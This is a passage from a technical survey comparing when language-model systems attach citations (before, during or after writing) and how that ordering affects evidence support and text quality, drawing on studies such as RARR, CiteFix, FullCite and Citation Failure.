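Editing a draft to match retrieved evidence can also introduce errors. One draft correctly said that *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. RARR changed this to MeTV, a channel that showed repeats, because the retrieved page advertised the series on that channel. Another draft said that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand.

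The Simpson case suggests that synthesizing first and leaving the facts for later can fail, because a conclusion may depend on a fact that the editor changes. Consistent with this, RARR's revisions made short answers drawn from the factual passages about 5% more accurate but slightly reduced accuracy on the reasoning questions.

### Matching each claim to a passage

A simpler design attaches sources without changing the text. A program splits the answer into claims, a retriever finds the most similar passages for each claim, and an entailment classifier tests whether any of those passages supports it. Schreieder and colleagues liken this kind of search to citation recommendation, an older task in which a program suggests references for existing text.

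Splitting a sentence into claims partly answers Slobodkin and colleagues' objection that a finished sentence may need a set of snippets and that there are too many sets to search. "The ferry was out of service from March 2019 to May 2021" needs both passages A and B, but "The ferry stopped in March 2019" needs only A and "The ferry returned in May 2021" needs only B. The retriever reduces the number of tests. Testing 30 claims against 100 passages takes 3,000 calls to the classifier, while testing each claim against only the five most similar passages takes 150.

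Some systems skip the classifier and cite whatever the retriever ranks first. Suppose a finished answer about a ferry contains the two claims below, and a basic matcher counts how many of each claim's distinct words appear in each passage.

| Claim | Shared with A | Shared with B | Supported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The harbour authority repaired the pier before the ferry sailed again in May 2021." | 3 of 12 | 10 of 12 | Neither |
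| "Divers saw that the columns holding up the pier had cracked." | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | A |

Passage B is easily the best match for the claim about repairs, because it contains every word except "repaired" and "before". The claim depends on those two words, and nothing in B supports them. The accurate claim about the columns shares only three words with each passage, so the passages tie. (One of B's three is the "up" in "gone up by a third".) No minimum score would accept the supported claim and reject the unsupported one.

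A matcher that compares meanings would probably link the columns to Passage A. But it would probably still rank B first for the repairs, since B is about the same pier and the ferry's return. A good entailment classifier would reject B, and the claim about the repairs would have no citation.

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* includes a matcher of this kind. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, wrote the answers, and then two similarity searches chose supporting sentences from the documents. On biomedical questions, F1 was 47.4 for citing the right documents and 16.8 for citing the right passages within them. On ExpertQA, the figures were 82.5 and 32.7. According to the paper, the most similar span is not always the best evidence.

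Documents that are on topic but don't contain the answer are common even in datasets built for attribution. The same team discarded about 350 examples from ASQA because the documents gave background without explicit support, which left 580 questions. One discarded example paired a question about who won the Battle of Philippi in the American Civil War with a short biography of Thomas Morris, a general on the winning side. A similarity search could easily rank the biography highly, but it described his career and his service early in the war without saying who won the battle.

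### Correcting citations already in the text

Some systems start from an answer that already has citations and change only the markers. Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) developed one such method, *CiteFix*, at Amazon after auditing a question-answering product. For one model they tested, about 80% of the facts that the cited source didn't support appeared in another retrieved document, so correcting the markers could fix most of that model's citation errors.

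CiteFix splits the answer at its citations into "factual points". If the model gave point xᵢ two citations, CiteFix replaces them with the two documents that score highest for that point. In one version, the score for document dⱼ is

sᵢⱼ = 0.8 · k(xᵢ, dⱼ) + 0.2 · r(q, dⱼ)

Here k measures shared words, and r is the retriever's score for how relevant the document is to the question q. Other versions use BERTScore or ask a language model to name the best source. The team also fine-tuned the BERTScore model on pairs of documents in which one supports a point and the other doesn't.

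Human auditors checked the results on 50 questions. The gains below are relative to the same model's uncorrected answers, and the times are 90th-percentile values for a single factual point.

| Correction method | Gain in correctly cited facts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 12.0% | 0.014 s |
| Shared words and relevance to the question | 13.6% | 0.015 s |
| BERTScore | 3.2% | 0.389 s |
| Fine-tuned BERTScore | 13.7% | 0.389 s |
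| Language model | 7.0% | 1.586 s |

Counting shared words worked better than asking a language model and took about a hundredth of the time. Perhaps the answers stayed close to the wording of their sources, which would make shared words a good clue. The version that combines shared words and relevance worsened the citations of another model, which already cited well. That model's lead in correctly cited facts over the first model's uncorrected answers fell from 14.9% to 10.7%.

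In the main result, about 15% more questions passed all the auditors' criteria. There were only 50 questions, so that is at most seven extra passes.

CiteFix also returns exactly as many citations as it received, so it can't remove a citation or add one to a sentence that has none. If no document supports a point, it still cites the closest one. The ferry answer's unsupported "after repairs" would therefore keep its citation to Passage B.

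*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* describes a similar repair for quotations. The model quotes a source after each claim, and if the quotation isn't exact, a program replaces it with the most similar text in the cited document. This fixes copying errors but not irrelevant quotations, because the program doesn't check the quotation against the claim.

### Writing again until every claim passes

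Li and colleagues let the model replace the whole answer. Their system splits a draft into sentences and uses each sentence as a search query on Wikipedia. A GPT model checks whether the sentence is factual, based on the retrieved passages. If it is, the system cites those passages for the sentence. If any sentence fails, the model receives the question, the failed sentences and the relevant passages, and writes a new answer. The cycle repeats until every sentence passes or the system reaches a preset number of attempts.

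The paper describes a method in which a sentence fails if no passage supports it, but the checking prompt in two of the experiments is more lenient. It tells the model to answer "Nonfactual" only if the sentence contains factual errors, so a claim that the passages never mention can pass and receive a citation. The claim about repairs to the pier could pass this way, because Passage B doesn't contradict it.

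Li and colleagues acknowledge that the checker can also draw on what it learned in training. They tested it on 147 false statements from answers by an early ChatGPT model. GPT-4 caught 54.4% of them when it had the retrieved passages and 30.6% when it didn't. Even with the passages, nearly half of the false statements would still have received a citation.

The evidence for rewriting is weaker. On 2,000 questions, the full system was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the plain model and 68.6% for a prompt that asked it to reason step by step. The 0.9-point lead over step-by-step reasoning is small enough to be due to chance. The model also only had to choose the better of two given answers, so the test gives little evidence about whether repeated rewriting improves a long text.

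### Checking a finished report

Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues (2026), in *Wyvern*, use newer models to check claims in long technical reports. Wyvern starts checking once the report is complete, but it is only partly answer-first because its writing agent places citations as it drafts.

An agent splits each paragraph into atomic claims of one fact each, and every claim inherits all of the paragraph's references. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, compares each claim with summaries of those references and, if they don't seem to support it, checks the full texts before giving a verdict. Another agent then rewrites claims that are merely imprecise and removes the other unsupported ones. It has the whole section as context, so that the edited text doesn't repeat or contradict itself. A final agent adjusts the headings to fit the remaining text.

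The team scored 27 reports before and after this stage. Recall here is the percentage of claims, not sentences, that their cited sources support.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall, all claims | 60.92 | 73.79 |
| Citation recall, claims with citations only | 84.34 | 94.64 |
| Citation precision | 67.15 | 75.45 |

This before-and-after comparison is cleaner than most because the topics, sources and drafts stayed the same. Missing citations account for about five in six of the remaining failures. Judging by the two recall figures, about 22% of the claims in the final reports had no citation, and a check that starts from a paragraph's own references has nothing to compare those claims with.

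The scores don't distinguish the effect of rewriting from that of deletion, which also raises recall. Language models did the scoring, though their judgments matched human judgments on 56 of 60 sampled claims.

The two-stage check saves work, but it accepts any claim that seems to match a summary without checking the full text, even though a model wrote the summary and may have made a mistake in it. Motetti and colleagues also found a plainly false statement that was faithful to its source, because the source was wrong.

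### Support found after the fact

The main objection to answer-first citation is that it can add a source to a claim the model wrote from memory or guessed, which suggests that the model read the fact somewhere. Gemini let users check a response against web search, and Google acknowledged in a 2024 help page that the link beside a matching statement was "not necessarily" what the app had used to write it.

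A defender of writing the answer first can reply that readers mainly need to know whether a claim holds up, which is a separate question from where the model got it. But a search that starts from a claim tends to find text that agrees with it. One of RARR's test passages included the claim that California produces the most peaches. When the researchers searched with that sentence, they found an article that repeated the claim. When PaLM first turned it into the question "Which state produces the most peaches?", the search found a newer article that named South Carolina. The automatic scores barely reflected this difference. On the factual answers, the combined score for support and preservation was 67.8 with sentences and 68.1 with questions.

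Searching harder makes the problem worse. Suppose that a classifier wrongly accepts a similar but unsupportive passage 5% of the time, and that the system tries k passages for each claim. If the errors are independent, the chance that an unsupported claim ends up with a citation is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

With ten passages this is 40%. The true figure would be lower because real errors overlap, but each extra passage still makes a bad claim more likely to pass.

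The usual reply is that a strict checker can have an unsupported claim rewritten or removed instead of attaching a citation that only seems to support it. Microsoft described a correction feature of this kind in 2024. When the feature detects an ungrounded sentence, a language model compares the sentence with the source document. The feature may drop the sentence if nothing in it relates to the source. Otherwise, the model rewrites it to agree with the source. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, "SuperWidget v2.1" becomes "SuperWidget v2.2" because the source gives the later version. In the ferry example, the claim about repairs would be shortened to "The ferry sailed again in May 2021".

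The objection assumes a checker that treats similarity between a claim and a passage as support, as CiteFix does, or that accepts any claim the passages don't contradict, as the prompt in *Citation-Enhanced Generation* allows. The reply assumes a checker that rejects a claim when the passages neither support nor contradict it, ignores what it learned in training, and receives the right passage whenever one exists.

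That last condition is hard to meet in a large collection. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 1,000 Wikipedia passages as new claims and then searched 64 million passages for support. GPT-4 found support in the top ten results for 75.7% of the claims, but people who checked a sample of 100 judged that the original passage supported 94%. A system that deleted every claim for which it found no support would therefore have lost roughly a fifth of those that had a source, though a better retriever would lose fewer.

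The reply is stronger when the model has written from a few documents, because the checker can then read all of them, which rules out a failed search as the reason a claim lacks support. It is weakest for closed-book drafts, where the system must either keep claims it can't find support for or delete some that are true and well documented.

### Two services that cite finished text

Cohere's *RAG Citations*, part of its developer documentation, describes two ways to cite sources in answers shown as the model writes them. In the default "accurate" mode, the model writes the entire answer, then adds citations for specific segments. In "fast" mode, it generates citations inline. According to Cohere, accurate mode may be slightly slower, and fast mode is slightly less precise in the relevance of its citations. The cited segments can be very short. In one example, "Emperor penguins" links to a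 document about tall penguins and "Antarctica" to one about their habitats. Cohere's *Citations for tool use (function calling)* describes the same default for answers based on output from other software, such as a weather lookup.

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that checks and cites text but doesn't write it. A developer sends it a finished text, written by a person or a model, along with up to 200 reference texts. The service treats each sentence as one claim and cites the references that support it. A sentence that the references only partly support gets no citation. In one example, the references name Kate Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio as the stars of *Titanic*, so "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" goes uncited. The service also marks sentences such as "Here is what I found" as needing no check.

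The developer can set the service's strictness threshold from 0 to 1, with a default of 0.6. A higher threshold gives fewer but stronger citations. Google Cloud suggests using the threshold in chatbots to filter out responses that probably contain invented claims, but the service itself doesn't rewrite or delete anything.

In another example on the same page, the sentence "It was released in 1997" cites a text about the film that describes the ship's sinking in 1912 but doesn't give the release date, which is in the other reference text. This may be an error in the documentation and not real output from the service, but it is the same mistake as citing Passage B for the repairs to the pier.

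## Does the order change how well claims are supported?

Very few experiments change only the order of citing and writing. Most also change the program that picks the sources or the amount of text the model receives, so a difference in their scores may have little to do with the order.

### One model trained in both orders

The closest to a controlled test is in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model with the same questions, retrieved sections of law and training settings. One version wrote its reasoning, then its answer, then a list of the sections it cited, while the other put the list between the reasoning and the answer. Training rewarded both versions for citing the right sections and for giving answers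 close in meaning to a reference answer.

| Test set | Measure | Answer, then citations | Citations, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial law | Citation F1 | 70.2 | 65.5 |
| | Coverage of the reference answer | 72.1 | 70.7 |
| | Consistency with the reference answer | 85.5 | 85.3 |
| Tax rulings | Citation F1 | 24.8 | 21.7 |
| | Coverage of the reference answer | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| | Consistency with the reference answer | 60.0 | 53.3 |

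Citing last did better on five of the six scores. On commercial law, the gap in citation F1 is about ten times the larger standard deviation across three rounds of generation. But those rounds reused one trained model per format, so they don't show how much the scores would change with retraining. Citation F1 here measures how well the listed sections match the ones annotators chose, not whether a section supports any particular sentence.

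A bigger limitation is that the model reasoned before writing either block in both versions. It may have chosen its sources, its answer or both while reasoning. If so, swapping the blocks changed the order in which it wrote the citations and the answer more than the order in which it chose them.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest that writing the answer helps the model gather the information it needs before it lists its sources. In Huang and colleagues' ablation of FRONT, however, quoting first raised citation F1 by up to five points. One possible reason for the difference is that FRONT's quotes put the evidence itself right before the answer, while a list of section numbers gives the model no new information to use in writing it.

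A medical system relies on a similar idea. Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, argue that it is easier to judge which sentences in a patient's notes matter when there is a draft answer to compare them with. GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 drafts one or more answers, then labels every sentence in the notes as essential, supplementary or not relevant to those drafts. It then writes the final answer from the sentences it kept. This final step is citation-first by the definitions used here, even though the drafts are written before the evidence is selected.

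The system came third in a shared task on finding evidence, with an F1 of 62.9, but this result is weak evidence about the effect of order. A vote among seven runs scored about three points higher than the best single run. Arvan and colleagues count this gain as support for drafting first, though they attribute it mainly to the diversity of the runs. They add that the number of drafts and the reasoning effort varied between runs, so they couldn't isolate the effect of any one factor.

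### Citing during or after writing, on four datasets

Saxena and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with four methods that cite during generation and four that cite afterwards. All used Llama 3.1 8B except CiteBART, a model trained to cite scientific papers. The methods that cite during generation produce text and markers together, not in the separate stages of citation-first generation, so the results compare only inline and answer-first citation.

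The four datasets are ALCE, LongBench-Cite (questions about long documents), REASONS (sentences from scientific papers that need a reference) and FEVER (short factual claims to verify). The paper calls citation F1 "citation correctness". Coverage is the share of ground-truth citations that appear in the response. Each cell below gives correctness, then coverage.

| Dataset | Inline, with retrieval | Answer-first, with retrieval | Inline, advanced | Answer-first, advanced |
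|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9; 34.0 | 34.0; 62.0 | 20.5; 37.2 | 42.2; 74.8 |
| LongBench-Cite | 16.7; 57.7 | 9.3; 78.0 | 12.1; 65.2 | 11.5; 78.2 |
| REASONS | 28.2; 80.2 | 27.2; 81.4 | 27.2; 97.0 | 25.9; 98.9 |
| FEVER | 76.9; 70.2 | 67.1; 75.4 | 93.7; 27.2 | 76.6; 74.4 |

The "advanced" methods differ in much more than timing. The inline one retrieves evidence and reasons step by step before it answers, while the answer-first one is Li and colleagues' system of repeated checking and rewriting. The two retrieval methods are more comparable because both use the same model with the same kind of search and reranking. In that pair, answer-first citation had higher coverage on all four datasets, by 1 to 28 points. Inline citation had higher correctness on three of the four, with an average of 38.4 against 34.4 for answer-first citation.

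The coverage advantage is hard to interpret. The paper defines both recall and coverage as the share of ground-truth citations that the system found, but on FEVER the advanced inline method had a recall of 88.1% and a coverage of 27.2%. On REASONS, an inline method without retrieval had a recall of 2.0% and a coverage of 95.4%. One of the paper's figures labels the measure "entailed coverage", so coverage may count any source that a classifier accepts as support. Under the stated definitions, a correctness of 94% and a coverage of 27% can't both be right, and coverage is the paper's main reason for recommending answer-first citation.

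In the prompts without retrieval, the inline version includes numbered source sentences, while the answer-first version, as printed, contains only the question. The answer-first prompt tells the model to answer, then insert markers, and return only the finished text with its references. Read literally, that is inline citation from memory. Yet this method scored 88.1 for correctness on ALCE, with perfect precision, while the answer-first method with retrieval scored 34.0. If a model found sources that much better without a search, it would contradict the paper's conclusion that retrieval matters most, so a difference in scoring seems more likely.

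Two expert annotators also rated 100 outputs for each combination of method and dataset. They found every claim supported in 78% of the answer-first outputs and 69% of the inline ones. Some citations were invented or fell outside the reference set in 37% of the answer-first outputs and 41% of the inline ones. With more than a thousand outputs in each group, chance probably doesn't explain the nine-point gap in support. But the averages pool all the methods, including those without retrieval, and cover different mixes of tasks. Eight of the 14 inline combinations come from ALCE and LongBench-Cite, compared with six of the 13 answer-first ones. On FEVER, the answer-first methods also received a fixed statement, so they couldn't introduce errors by rewording it.

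### Two kinds of "posthoc" in one table

FullCite, the method introduced in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, has the model write a document number and an exact quotation after each claim. It comes in three variants. In the first, the prompt asks for this format. In the second, software restricts the model to valid document numbers and to wording from the documents. The third, called "posthoc", is the quotation repair described in the previous section.

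The name is misleading about order because the model picks its source while writing, and the repair only corrects the wording of the quotation. The paper's real answer-first system is a baseline called generate-then-retrieve, a similarity matcher that finds sources for answers written by Gemma 3 12B.

Each cell in the table gives F1 for citing the right documents, F1 for citing the right snippets within them, and the similarity in meaning between each claim and its cited snippet. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions.

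| System | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, inline, prompt only | 18.2; 12.4; 63.6 | 36.6; 28.8; 69.4 | 42.2; 16.0; 69.2 |
| Gemma, inline, restricted | 39.4; 30.0; 72.2 | 38.9; 20.8; 76.1 | 56.1; 27.3; 68.0 |
| Gemma, inline, repaired | 53.2; 41.8; 73.5 | 43.4; 20.9; 71.9 | 44.2; 30.1; 69.0 |
| Gemma, generate-then-retrieve | 93.7; 75.1; 42.9 | 47.4; 16.8; 57.3 | 82.5; 32.7; 42.4 |
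| Qwen3 8B, inline, prompt only | 33.9; 12.8; 56.6 | 58.1; 6.2; 64.9 | 56.4; 5.6; 64.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, inline, restricted | 74.6; 55.1; 51.6 | 43.4; 17.4; 53.5 | 65.8; 27.2; 53.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, inline, repaired | 81.0; 61.9; 52.2 | 49.3; 24.2; 56.8 | 53.9; 28.4; 56.8 |

The paper's headline result is that repair, which means fixing quotations and retrying bad outputs, raised Qwen's snippet score on ASQA from 12.8 to 61.9. Both scores come from inline citation, so the comparison does not measure the effect of citing later.

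The most useful comparison for order is between Gemma's repaired inline citations and generate-then-retrieve, which writes the answer first. Generate-then-retrieve was much better at finding the right snippets on ASQA, slightly better on ExpertQA and slightly worse on BioASQ. The ASQA result is less impressive than it looks, because ASQA supplies only 1.61 documents per question on average, compared with five for BioASQ, and a search over one or two short documents is very unlikely to fail.

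Failed outputs also complicate the ASQA results. If the model repeatedly breaks the format, FullCite returns a statement that it can't answer from the documents. This happened on 41.7% of ASQA questions with repair and 56.6% with the restricted variant, compared with 0.2% when the prompt only asked for citations. Either these failures were scored as zeros and account for much of the inline deficit, or they were excluded and the inline scores cover only questions without such failures.

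Inline citation scores higher on similarity in almost every case, even though generate-then-retrieve picks its snippets by similarity. The paper advises caution here, because when a model writes a claim and a quotation together, the two tend to resemble each other whether or not the source supports the claim.

The inline variants also favoured early documents. On BioASQ, 82% to 84% of their citations went to the first two of the five documents, compared with 40% for an even spread. Answer-first citation would remove this bias if it affects only the citation markers and the later search for sources ignores document position. But if the model also draws its content mainly from early documents, a search that matches the text will reproduce the bias.

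### Which order won for which model

Buchmann and colleagues avoided much of this trouble by giving the model one long document and letting it use the whole document for every answer-first draft. The five models they tested are now several generations old, but no later comparison covers as many combinations of model, task and order. The table shows average evidence quality over six tasks. For some tasks, this is the share of statements that the cited passages support, and for others it is the F1 between the cited and annotated passages.

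| Model | Citation-first | Inline | Answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45.0 | 52.3 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4 | 44.0 | 60.3 | 47.2 |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 54.8 | 68.3 | 57.2 |
| Longchat 7B | 36.3 | 10.5 | 40.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.5 | 26.3 | 46.2 |

Inline citation was best for the two large models and the fine-tuned one. For the two small prompted models, it was by far the worst of the three methods, and answer-first citation was best. Buchmann and colleagues attribute this to small models' difficulty following instructions to extract evidence. That difficulty doesn't matter when a search engine does the citing.

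A search engine picked the evidence in both the citation-first and answer-first columns. Answer-first citation scores higher for all five models, but the whole lead comes from one task, summarizing government reports. There, GPT-4's evidence quality was 63 with answer-first citation and 27 with citation-first. A summary has no question to search with, so the citation-first system had to estimate which paragraphs mattered from their similarity to one another. The answer-first system could search with finished sentences that reused much of the report's wording.

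On the other five tasks, every model's average support score was higher with citation-first, by between 0.2 and 3.4 points. Most of this difference comes from questions about scientific papers, where GPT-4 scored 83 with citation-first and 68 with answer-first. The score on this task counts only the questions a model answered, and GPT-4 was worse at recognizing unanswerable questions with citation-first, so part of the gain may reflect which questions it declined.

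Without these two tasks, the two orders score within 1.3 points of each other for every model. This is to be expected, because the answer is a single label, such as "supported", in three of the four remaining tasks and averages three words in the fourth. Adding such a short answer to the question barely changes the search. An answer can improve the search for evidence only if it contains something that the question doesn't.

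Answer-first citation also did poorly on one of these tasks, which asks what a medical trial found, because of the same search engine. GPT-4 scored 24 with answer-first citation and 64 with inline citation. The search engine had almost nothing to match, while GPT-4, citing inline, could read the trial report and point to the passage it needed.

This study's findings on position conflict with FullCite's. The models' citations followed the distribution of the real evidence through the document, except in the report summaries. Buchmann and colleagues suggest that models may treat separate documents as ordered by relevance, as search results are, but not the pages of a single document.

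### Does retrieval quality explain the conflict?

Retrieval can have a much larger effect than order. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, adding retrieval raised inline correctness on FEVER from 27.2 to 76.9, while the largest gap in correctness between the two retrieval methods was about ten points. In the Thai experiment, the search had an F1 of only 48.1 on tax rulings, so neither format could have scored much higher than that.

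But poor retrieval before writing can't be the full explanation. Inline citation was far ahead with GPT-4 and far behind with Mistral, and in both cases the model had the whole document when writing. The models differed in how well they could pick out evidence compared with a search engine.

*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) tested this with 18 newer models. The models answered questions with inline citations, using sets of about 20 documents that always included the necessary evidence. For comparison, search engines received both the question and the correct answer. This is a generous version of answer-first citation, since a real system can't count on having the correct answer.

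The team also separated two kinds of failure that other studies mix together. A response failure is a wrong answer, which no citation could support, while a citation failure is a right answer whose citations leave out some of the evidence. Suppose a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another dates a coup in Kinshasa to 28 March 2004. If a model gives the right date but cites only the second document, that is a citation failure, because a reader can't confirm from that document that Kinshasa is the capital.

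The table shows recall, the percentage of necessary documents that a system cited, first on all questions and then only on those the model answered correctly. MuSiQue and NeoQA require combining facts from several documents.

| Citing system | MuSiQue: all, correct only | NeoQA: all, correct only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, inline | 44.7, 54.3 | 63.6, 61.6 |
| Qwen3 32B, inline | 62.5, 76.1 | 75.9, 81.4 |
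| GPT-5.2, inline | 80.2, 87.0 | 92.8, 93.8 |
| Dragon, a search engine given the right answer | 70.4 | 68.0 |

On questions that needed only one document, nearly all models with more than 3 billion parameters had a recall above 95% on correct answers, so a different order could not have improved it much. On the harder questions, the search engine's citations were clearly better than those of Llama 3.1 8B but clearly worse than those of GPT-5.2. Saxena and colleagues ran almost all their methods on Llama 3.1 8B, so their recommendation may hold for small models but not for current large ones.

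MuSiQue scores rise by 4 to 20 points for all 18 models when only correct answers count, so some apparent citation errors come from wrong answers. This may not explain the whole rise, though, because the questions a model gets right are probably easier, and their evidence may be easier to find too. Each model also gets a different set of questions right, so a fair comparison of the two orders would use the questions that both systems answered correctly, alongside the results for all questions.

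The search engines and the models also made different mistakes. Models were good at citing the document that contained the answer but poor at citing earlier links in the chain, like the one naming Kinshasa as the capital. The search engines did relatively better on some of those links because they also searched with the question. Buchmann and Gurevych combined a model's probability for each citation with its attention to each document and the scores from two search engines. This combination had the best average for all six models they tested it on. The choice between orders may therefore matter somewhat less in systems that cite while writing and then search again.

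### Does closed-book drafting explain it?

In Gao and colleagues' 2023 tests, answers written with inline citations were far better supported than answers drafted without access to the documents. The gap should shrink when the drafting model can read the documents, if lack of access caused it.

In Buchmann and colleagues' study, where the model could read the sources while writing its answer, inline citation led answer-first generation by 13 points for GPT-4 and only 4 for GPT-3.5, and it trailed for the two small models. The studies used different tasks and scores, so subtracting one gap from the other would be meaningless, but the direction is what the closed-book explanation predicts. The remaining lead must have some other cause, most likely that a search engine, not the language model, added the citations to the answer-first drafts.

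Claims drafted from memory can still be well supported. In generate-then-retrieve, Gemma appears to have written its answers without the documents, yet the system had the best snippet score on ASQA. When the search covers one or two relevant documents, most true statements about the topic will have some match in them. By contrast, Gao and colleagues searched 100 passages for each sentence, many of them irrelevant.

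Buchmann and Gurevych's results help show whether a model neglects its sources when it already knows the answer. They compared questions whose facts were probably in the training data with questions whose facts probably weren't. On two datasets, prior knowledge improved some models' citations and worsened others', and on MuSiQue it clearly helped. So knowing a fact in advance doesn't in itself lead to worse citations when the model has documents to cite. The problem with a closed-book draft is more likely that it contains details or wording that no available passage matches.

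### Does citation length explain it?

Slobodkin and colleagues' citation-first system scored lower on support in summarization than the inline system it was compared with, possibly because it cited short spans while the inline system cited whole documents. Wang and colleagues' granularity study indicates roughly how much the length of the cited text can matter when the order stays the same.

For statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, GPT-OSS 120B had a citation F1 of 0.393 when the document was split into two-sentence chunks and 0.773 with eight-sentence chunks. With two-sentence chunks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.536 and beat both Llama 3.3 70B (0.398) and GPT-OSS 120B. With four-sentence chunks, both larger models overtook it. Since chunk size can reverse the ranking of an 8-billion- and a 120-billion-parameter model, it could also reverse the ranking of two citation orders that differ by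 five points.

Their precision measure favours long chunks, but recall doesn't, because the judge reads all the cited text together. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, recall was highest below the largest available chunk size. Chunk size therefore seems to affect both how well models cite and how their citations are scored. The comparison is still imperfect because the models wrote new answers for each chunk size and the researchers sorted the statements by amount of cited text afterwards, so the statements compared weren't identical.

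The length of the cited text explains well why citation-first systems look worse against whole-document citations. It can't explain the Thai result, because both formats cited whole sections of law. It also can't explain why the best order changed with the model in Buchmann and colleagues' tests, where every order cited passages of the same type. The relative skill of the model and the search engine better explains the results of those tests.

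### An experiment that would isolate order

A controlled test would start from fixed documents that contain all the necessary evidence, which removes retrieval from the comparison. One language model would do all the writing and all the citing. The documents would come in numbered chunks of, say, four sentences, with the same limit on chunks per sentence in every condition. Four conditions would be enough:

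| Condition | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Citation-first, open | Choose chunks for each planned sentence | Write from the plan, with all documents visible |
| Citation-first, restricted | Reuse the same choices | Write with only the chosen chunks visible |
| Inline | Plan the sentences without choosing sources | Write and cite together, with all documents visible |
| Answer-first | Plan the sentences without choosing sources | Write with all documents visible, then choose chunks |

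The plans matter because a citation-first system normally organizes its answer before writing, and that alone might improve the text. The restricted condition matters because earlier results from staged and interleaved systems suggest that limiting what the writer can see accounts for much of the benefit. Comparing the two citation-first conditions measures the effect of that limit, while comparing the open condition with answer-first measures the effect of order.

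A further step would show where any difference comes from. Take the citation-first texts, remove their citations and have the answer-first procedure cite them again. Let F be the support score of the citation-first outputs, R the score of the same texts after this second round of citing, and A the score of the answer-first outputs. Then

F − A = (F − R) + (R − A)

The first bracket compares two sets of citations on the same text, so it measures the effect of choosing sources before the wording exists. The second compares two texts with citations added by the same procedure, so it measures how far the order changed what the model wrote. If F were 80, R 78 and A 72, the order would have improved support by eight points, two through the choice of citations and six through the writing.

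The test would need more questions than most of these studies used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, a paired comparison needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) · σ / δ)²

questions, where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two orders on a single question. If σ is 30 points, which is a guess, detecting a five-point difference takes about 280 questions and a three-point difference about 780. With the 45 questions in Slobodkin and colleagues' question-answering test, the smallest difference that the researchers could reliably detect would be 12 or 13 points. Averaging over several answers per question would lower σ.

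Human raters should judge at least a sample of the outputs without knowing which condition produced them, because an automatic classifier may favour copied wording, which the restricted condition probably encourages. The researchers should also count uncited sentences as unsupported in every condition.

If a model reasons before answering and its reasoning names the passages it will use, it has chosen its sources before writing the answer, even in an answer-first condition. Researchers could switch the reasoning off, or allow it and record whether the model picked its sources there. For trained models, the Thai design needs only a few additions: several training runs per format, a version without the reasoning block, and a pair of formats in which the model copies out the text of each section either before or after its answer. Comparing those two formats would test whether FRONT gained from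 quoting first or simply from learning to quote.

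## What grounding costs in wording, meaning and fluency

Choosing and citing sources could make an answer stiffer, less complete than one written without that constraint, more prone to error, or more computationally demanding. These problems can occur separately, so a single quality score can't distinguish them. For example, a string of quotations can be stiff but correct.

Hirsch and colleagues (2025) made the fullest comparison of text quality. They ran three systems on the test sets that Slobodkin and colleagues had used a year earlier. One system wrote without citations, one cited inline with the ALCE prompt, and one was the chain-of-thought variant of *Attribute First, then Generate*.

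### Closer in wording or closer in meaning?

The figures after ± are standard errors. The paper gives none for METEOR or MAUVE.

| Task | System | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore | BLEURT | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | No citations | 19.2 ± 0.6 | 28.3 | 86.4 ± 0.2 | 43.0 ± 0.7 | 59.8 |
| | Inline | 19.4 ± 0.6 | 27.3 | 86.1 ± 0.2 | 38.2 ± 0.8 | 63.7 |
| | Citation-first | 21.1 ± 0.7 | 29.7 | 86.6 ± 0.2 | 41.1 ± 0.9 | 84.9 |
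| Questions | No citations | 37.2 ± 3.2 | 45.6 | 90.7 ± 0.6 | 60.5 ± 1.7 | 81.5 |
| | Inline | 34.4 ± 2.7 | 44.3 | 90.1 ± 0.5 | 56.8 ± 1.7 | 90.6 |
| | Citation-first | 38.2 ± 2.7 | 46.1 | 90.6 ± 0.6 | 58.5 ± 1.8 | 96.7 |

Citation-first generation scores highest on ROUGE-L, METEOR and MAUVE in both tasks, and uncited writing scores highest on BLEURT. Hirsch and colleagues conclude that citation-first text shares more words with the references, while uncited text is closer to them in meaning. They consider the two about equal overall and the inline system worse.

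The part about meaning depends entirely on BLEURT. BERTScore also estimates closeness in meaning, and it puts citation-first slightly ahead in summarization and slightly behind in question answering. Most of the gaps are also small compared with their errors. If two averages have standard errors a and b, the error of the gap between them is roughly √(a² + b²), which gives these results for citation-first minus uncited:

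| Measure | Summarization | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | +1.9 ± 0.9 | +1.0 ± 4.2 |
| BERTScore | +0.2 ± 0.3 | −0.1 ± 0.8 |
| BLEURT | −1.9 ± 1.1 | −2.0 ± 2.5 |

Only the ROUGE-L gap in summarization reaches two standard errors. With six independent comparisons and no real differences, at least one gap that large would appear about one time in five. However, the formula treats the two sets of scores as unrelated. Because both systems worked on the same tasks, a paired analysis could give smaller standard errors. The loss in meaning may be real, since the BLEURT difference is in the same direction in both tasks, but these data don't establish it.

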